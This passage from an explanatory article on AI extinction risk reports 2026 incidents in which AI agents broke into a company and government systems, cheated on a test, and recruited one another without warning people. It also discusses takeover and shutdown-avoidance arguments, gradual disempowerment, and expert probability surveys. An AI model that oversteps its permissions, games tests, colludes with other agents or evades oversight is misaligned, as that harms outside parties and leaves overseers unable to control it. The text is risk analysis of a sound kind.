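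*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case on August 6. Its model had also reached the internet by mistake during a test with Irregular. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites unnamed sources who said the model changed another company's internal systems. Irregular said the model had not escaped its test environment or done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta has not named the affected company or said whether the incident exposed any data.

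Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has published evidence from its own tests of AI agents. Agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions, including creating fake identities, across 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), according to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (2026). The institute found no real-world harm but described some of the behavior as "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people", in a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

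### Reports of agents entering government systems

Less is known about the cases that came out in the autumn. On September 23, the New York Times reported at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which reposted part of the story, attributes the account to researchers and government officials.

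Two days later, OpenAI said that its agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agents had also tried to hack a Department of Education website, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The headline *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) suggests something more serious than what OpenAI described at the SEC. The company said it had found only access to public information there, and no sign that agents had used SEC credentials or changed anything (*OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, CBS News, 2026).

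The Australian case appears to be more serious. In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to the country's healthcare systems, which he called "obviously unacceptable". Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, calls it arguably the first time an AI system had breached a government network. In October, Anthropic reported that its agents had interfered with government websites during testing, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

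None of these accounts relies on the lawsuit that nonprofits filed against AI companies in November. The claims in that lawsuit are only allegations until a court rules on them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the attack in late July. On August 7, it delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, Axios reported. OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen and test the security of its research systems, and moved staff to work on safety. It said it was tightening its safeguards because of the July incident and Astra's abilities. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

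The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered both training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. The company's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* says the cause was a research model that had gained limited internet access. The pause began less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat of what happened in July, so the new controls were either not yet fully in place or not enough.

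OpenAI now says that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A fast shutdown would help only after someone had noticed a problem and given the order, and the company failed at that stage in June and July.

### Could a stronger swarm cause a catastrophe?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the July attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

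Damage on that scale would be hundreds of times California's $1 billion threshold, but far below the $10 trillion threshold proposed for a global catastrophe. Amodei's forecast covers what agents may be able to do by sometime between March and September 2027, and he presents it as a worry rather than the result of a calculation.

The argument assumes that agents will become more capable while their misalignment stays about the same. More capable agents seem very likely. Misalignment is harder to predict. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, which might reduce misalignment in general or might only teach the models to avoid the specific mistakes seen in July.

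One objection to Amodei's argument is that OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, so it ran them without the filters and instructions that it uses for customers. In a later experiment, those instructions and the software around them made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. The same reduction in July would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the agents recruited one another. The message board might never have grown if fewer agents had been willing to cheat, but it took only one agent to start it.

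This objection is a good reason to think that ordinary customers face less risk than the July attack suggests, but it is less reassuring about the companies' own laboratories. Developers test new models with guardrails off to find out what the models can do, so the most capable model in the world may spend its first weeks in those conditions. During that time, the public's safety depends on the test environment and the people watching it, and both failed in July. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that known precautions would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI did not take them even though it had the resources to do so.

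The low level of harm can also be read in more than one way. One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but it decided not to because of the "huge ethical risks". This suggests that some limits held even while the agents were breaking others, but the damage could have been worse if that agent had decided differently. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and Amodei's argument depends heavily on the answer.

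A botnet across the internet would also meet far more resistance. Hugging Face is one company, and it shut the agents out within about two days of the break-in. An internet-wide attack would alert thousands of security teams, many with their own AI tools. But those teams would have to remove the agents from millions of machines, and some of the July agents got back into OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left behind.

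The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that any of them were trying to hurt people. They took over computers, but none controlled a weapon, a laboratory or a power station. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against relying on monitoring, at least the kind companies had then, to catch dangerous behavior in time. They barely affect the argument that AI will never be able to cause extinction, because breaking into a company's servers requires far less ability than killing everyone.

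## Could an AI catastrophe kill everyone?

An AI catastrophe could possibly kill everyone, but nobody has shown in full how it would happen, and killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. More than eight billion people live in almost every environment on Earth, and they adapt when conditions change. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why the last survivors would die too.

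### The RAND study

Vermeer's article describes *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study he published at RAND in May 2025 with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, because some people would survive it.

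They examined three routes. The findings below come from Vermeer's article and from passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Even all 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but the team could not say whether it was likely | Remote communities would isolate themselves |
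| Deliberate change to the climate | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI | A huge industrial effort would have to stay hidden |

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving toward the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not say what an AI would add to the danger.

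They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough that nobody stops it
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

Without all four capabilities, the attempt would fail. The team also found that extinction was not plausible by any of these routes unless someone or something was trying to cause it. Faulty training could still give an AI that aim by accident. Vermeer accepts that someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That is a judgment about which risks are worth taking, which a feasibility study can't settle.

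The study mostly treats the routes one at a time. It acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine them, and that the survivors of one disaster would be less able to withstand the next.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that humans already know. This may be true, but nobody can assess an unspecified method. The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, only about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that won control in this way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

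The Dutch example is a poor guide to the number of deaths a takeover would require, because a foreign army had already invaded. But it exposes a gap in RAND's reasoning, which relies on survivors scattering and isolating themselves. That would be much harder for people who already lived under an AI's control. The Netherlands also regained its freedom because other countries defeated Germany, and after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside countries to help.

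### The takeover argument

The best-known case that an AI would take control comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call the book the closest thing there is to a standard case for AI doom, but they reject its argument for lack of evidence. They have a stake in the question because they work on AI, and their critics say this work will destroy the world.

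The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more cautious version of the argument, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and then criticizes. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that all of humanity will eventually lose power to them permanently. People could survive that loss, so Yudkowsky and Soares, who conclude that everyone dies, have more to prove.

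Their case depends on four premises: developers can't fully specify an AI's goals, power is useful for almost any goal, a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and humanity would get no second chance.

### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers make a modern AI by starting with billions of random numbers and adjusting them slightly, over and over, based on how good the system's outputs are, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant by giving it soil, water and light without knowing much about its DNA, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

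They use human evolution to show how the process can go wrong. Prehistoric people who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but they inherited a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might, given enough power, drug people so that they express happiness.

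The comparison with evolution is imperfect because evolution could not give early humans the idea of reproductive success, whereas language models learn human ideas about right and wrong from an enormous amount of text before developers shape their behavior. A model might therefore acquire a goal much closer to the one its developers intended.

Thorstad accepts that training will leave some misalignment, but points out that the takeover argument requires an extreme amount. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about harm to humanity, or value something else so strongly that getting enough of it would outweigh that harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad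 put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows what the model could say in a conversation, but it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves during a long task. Many of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. One agent, however, decided on ethical grounds not to use a key that could have deleted the company's servers. Thorstad might expect this mixed behavior from an agent that bends its principles but doesn't abandon them.

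The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three authors rated whether each study's test measured the intended property, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. The paper judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

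- For strategic deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), the evidence was positive but had significant weaknesses.
- For autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself without help, two studies pointed in opposite directions.
- For situational awareness, which includes an AI's knowledge of what it is, the evidence leaned against the property.

No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. But the review covered models only up to mid-2025. In the 2026 incidents, agents that were trying to cheat on a test attacked real companies, which provides some of the missing real-world evidence. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

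### Why power is useful for almost any goal

An AI could harm people without hating them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy orangutans' forests for the land. Whatever its goal, an AI would usually be more likely to achieve it with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

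Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, then

P(the best state requires staying on) = 9/10.

So an agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually avoid shutdown. But developers don't choose goals at random. They can train an agent to accept shutdown, and the calculation doesn't show how well that training will work. Thorstad concludes that theorems of this kind don't prove the claim that the takeover argument depends on.

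He also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore seek power, and that they would seek it even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. The takeover argument depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help almost everyone, but few people rob banks and even fewer try to rule the world, because they also care about other things.

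The July agents are evidence for the two weaker claims. They took passwords and control of computers to pass a test, but an agent with such a limited goal would have little use for the whole world, whereas one with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, would always have a use for more resources.

### Would a superintelligence win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program. People can be sure it will beat any human without knowing which moves it will make. They think even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster and work without rest.

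Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this argument builds its conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If "superintelligence" means a system that can achieve whatever it aims at, it wins by definition. The chess comparison also leaves out resources. Both players start with the same pieces, and a program that started with only its king would lose to a competent amateur. An AI would start without land, factories or an army.

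Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could get them by paying, tricking or blackmailing people, and by hacking the systems that run infrastructure. They mention a language model with an account on X that asked for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its followers. This shows that people will give money to an AI, but it is much less clear that an AI could use money to take control of a country while the government was trying to stop it.

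### No second chance

Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI systems could kill everyone and a time after. Developers will have to rely in the second period on methods they could test only in the first.

They give the example of making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. That wouldn't tell you much, because he would know the townspeople could still beat him up. Testing an AI by tricking it into believing it could take over has a similar weakness, because an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one you are worried about.

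One answer is to narrow the gap between "before" and "after". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people could each build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust, so no single step would take developers far from what they had tested.

Small errors could still build up. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of preserving the intended goals, and it takes 50 steps to reach superintelligence. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the goals survive is 0.99^50, or about 60%. That chance would be higher if each generation could find and fix the previous one's mistakes, and lower if an early mistake made later systems hide their mistakes.

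The premise is strongest if AI becomes dangerous suddenly. If its abilities grow more slowly, people may first see failed attempts to take control by systems that can do serious damage but can't win. The July attack was a harmless warning of this kind, and OpenAI changed its training and security in response. The central dispute about "AI as Normal Technology" is also whether warnings will keep coming before disasters. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". The reviewer agrees with about half of what they say.

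### Losing influence without an accident

In the takeover argument, an AI works against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever did that. In the paper's view, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they can't run without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

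If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, organizations that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Wages would no longer be people's main source of income. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. A ruler with automated police would not have to worry about them refusing orders.

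Institutions may fail to correct one another. For example, Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

People might lose influence but remain comfortable, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs, which could lead to extinction. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and the supply chains that keep them alive might fall into disuse.

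The argument is weakest where it moves from people living comfortably to people going extinct. A very rich economy could feed everyone at little cost, so it is not obvious that people would starve. The danger is that they would depend on generosity and have no way to demand support if it ended.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People have also organized, protested and changed how societies use a technology. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail.

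Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect competition to displace those who resist. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight, but they don't establish who would win. People would have the best chance of winning early on, while employers still need workers, who can strike, and governments still need soldiers, who can disobey.

### What pathway models add

A pathway model breaks a catastrophe into steps that people can examine separately. Chin made such models in 2025 because most writing on extinction from AI was vague about how it would happen. Each model links a hazard to an event and a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model that can help make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control separately because they call for different precautions.

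The more recent *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* continues the chain beyond mass death:

1. An AI system starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilization as a whole.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left also fail.
7. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses its prospects.

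Each step needs its own evidence. The July attack is evidence about the first two steps and, to some extent, about slow responses, but not about whether survivors could recover from a global disaster.

A long chain can make extinction look less likely than it is. If each of the six transitions had an independent 50% chance, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. But the transitions are not independent. An AI capable of defeating attempts to stop it would probably also be better at preventing a recovery, so one transition would make the next more likely. There may also be several chains, and blocking one leaves the others open. For these reasons, the model doesn't multiply the probabilities of the transitions together or include an estimate of the probability of extinction.

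### Physical limits and human labor

Even a very capable AI would depend on physical things that people can switch off or destroy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that an AI would need data centers, networks, robots, factories and power supplies to operate worldwide. But copies of the AI might remain dormant on scattered devices and start again once the power came back.

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who mine its materials, repair its machines and run its power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might manage without humans. Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the July attack, thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance it never happens.

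Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands, and that they break down too often. Six years before the debate, he had written that simple delivery robots would soon be everywhere, but they still weren't. He adds that much of the knowledge needed to make computer chips exists only in the heads of experienced workers. Cotra expects AI systems to learn it through training or trial and error.

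Lee's record with delivery robots is a good reason to doubt short forecasts for anything physical. But an AI might not need robots to do everything. Lee and Cotra both think AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces long before it could replace them. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might invent an entirely different technology, but Lee expects that would take decades.

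The need for human labor may therefore delay extinction without preventing it. An AI that planned ahead would keep people alive until it could do without them. Meanwhile, companies would be building the robots for their own profit. RAND researchers have warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from becoming tools of a hostile AI.

### AI systems that check one another, and time to react

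If many AI systems existed, some might protect people from others, and a system that tried to seize power would face opponents as fast as itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this plan would also have to work the first time, and that nobody knows how to make any of the systems care about people. Systems that didn't care might find it more useful to cooperate with one another than to protect people.

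The July attack supports this worry, because the agents recruited one another and none of them warned a person. But nearly all of them ran on the same model, and all came from one company. Systems from different companies, with different training and a reward for reporting misbehavior, might act differently.

People might also have time to react, since an attack that takes months could be discovered before it is finished. RAND's extinction scenarios involve large preparations, and the climate scenario requires so much industrial production that it would be hard to hide. However, an AI could conceal what it was doing or wait until people depended on it too much to switch it off. In 2026, companies took between several days and several months to notice break-ins by AI agents that made little effort to deceive people, though a secret factory would leave far more evidence than a computer break-in.

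### Which premises divide people most

The disagreement is less about whether extinction is physically possible than you might expect. Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard to cause but doesn't rule it out, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their argument on any particular method. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could survive without people, which greatly affects how urgent the problem is, but Lee also thinks AI will probably reach that point eventually.

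The takeover argument depends mostly on two other questions. The first is whether training will produce AI systems that would pursue their goals even if humanity died out or lost its freedom as a result. Thorstad sees no good evidence for misalignment that severe, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is the normal result of current methods. The second is whether people will be able to learn from smaller failures before they face a fatal one. Someone who expects plenty of warnings can accept that early systems will be badly misaligned and still be optimistic, because developers would have time to correct them.

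Gradual disempowerment depends on whether people would notice that they were losing influence and manage to act together in time, rather than on either of those questions.

Better experiments could narrow the disagreement about what training produces. They will help less with the question of whether humanity would get a second chance, because researchers can't give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and then start again if it does.

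## How likely do researchers and forecasters think extinction is?

The median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 well below 1%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from computer scientists that range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). These figures measure what people believe, and a small change in a question can change the answers a lot.

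### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

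| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The outcome includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so these figures are closer to estimates of existential risk than of extinction risk. A consistent respondent would give extinction alone the same probability or a lower one.

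Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Since 85% of the researchers didn't take part, the survey might have attracted people who were already worried. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most convincing evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so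 committed safety campaigners can't have produced the result.

But that finding also shows that people can answer 5% with little thought. They might choose it as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint from critics, that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts society from present harms such as discrimination. This complaint is about priorities, so it could be right even if the 5% figure were accurate.

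### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers know about AI but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The rules rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

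According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers expected the two groups to move toward agreement as they exchanged knowledge and arguments, but the groups didn't. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, both had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters had been further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the chances they gave to the scores that language models actually reached on three tests:

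| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% a little less, at least if they gave a low figure because they expected AI to advance slowly. It isn't a strong reason, because their errors on the three tests all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly, and so are closer to one mistake than three. A forecaster could also misjudge test scores and still be right that killing everyone is extremely hard.

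### The newest panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. Its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The panel gave the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

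| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panelists put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid, and the risk by 2030 about twelve times higher. Their main reason was that fast progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale, which is much the same dispute people have over the takeover argument.

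The wave did not include a question about extinction. Sudden extinction would also kill more than 10% of people, so a consistent panelist would give it a probability no higher than the figures in the table, and probably much lower.

The panel also estimated the chance of a far smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while members of the public said 35%. Superforecasters thus considered this smaller disaster slightly more likely than experts did, although they had considered extinction less likely in 2022.

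The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest attempt to describe expert opinion. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report says current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. To cause one, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut it down. Expert views on how likely a loss of control is "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its description of current systems may already be too reassuring.

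Other recent surveys leave out probabilities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk is not what concerns them. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about false information, which 86% of the AI Impacts respondents who rated it considered a substantial or extreme concern. The London survey had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, and the team did not treat the answers as predictions.

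Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of 2026, but the two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the size of any shift is unclear.

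### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the variation comes from wording. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 10% for extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control" AI, but 5% for the same outcome through AI advances of any kind. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. Different people answered each question, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but random groups this large should not differ so much by chance. Naming a specific cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine.

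Grace and colleagues mention a much more extreme case, a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. People gave far lower figures after seeing the odds of other very unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher answers, so the effect on them is probably smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

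Readers can also mistake a forecast of how experts will vote for the probability of an event. LEAP's experts expected, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 of 100 colleagues would choose that scenario, the result would still be 23%, even if none of them thought the scenario had a 23% chance of coming true. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its description of the result after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

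Time spans make estimates hard to compare as well. To turn a 10% risk over ten years into a yearly risk, assume that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving each year, multiplied by itself ten times, must then equal 90%:

yearly risk = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year.

The survey median of a 5% risk over 100 years is equivalent to about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade is equivalent to over 1% a year, about 20 times higher. These yearly figures assume a constant rate for simplicity, but the risk would presumably stay low until AI reached some dangerous level and then rise sharply.

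The median answer from AI Impacts respondents was 5% both with a 100-year time limit and with no limit. Perhaps they think AI will cause a disaster within a century or not at all, or perhaps they considered only whether the risk was a serious possibility and ignored the dates.

Assumptions about AI progress affect these estimates just as they affect p(doom). Someone who accepts both of LEAP's medians for 2100 would put the overall risk at 6% if they thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, but at 3% if they gave rapid progress only a one-in-eight chance. Estimates can also depend on assumptions about policy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites one OpenAI employee's reported estimate of 70% within three years, which applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

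Estimates may also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be more worried than average, but that may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked after more than two further years of AI progress.

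Concern also seems to be related to knowledge of the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may persuade people, but it is just as possible that only people who are already worried bother to learn them.

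Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey question. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but made them less certain. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about p(doom), so their 10% estimate probably reflects human opinion and adds very little evidence.

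Finally, a summary or headline about what AI researchers think could honestly use either the median or the mean. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, which is close to what AI Impacts found. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay the same if the most worried person said 99%. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so a few very high ones can raise it a lot. The mean is better for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, while the median is better for someone who suspects that the extreme answers are careless.

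### Do these probabilities mean anything?

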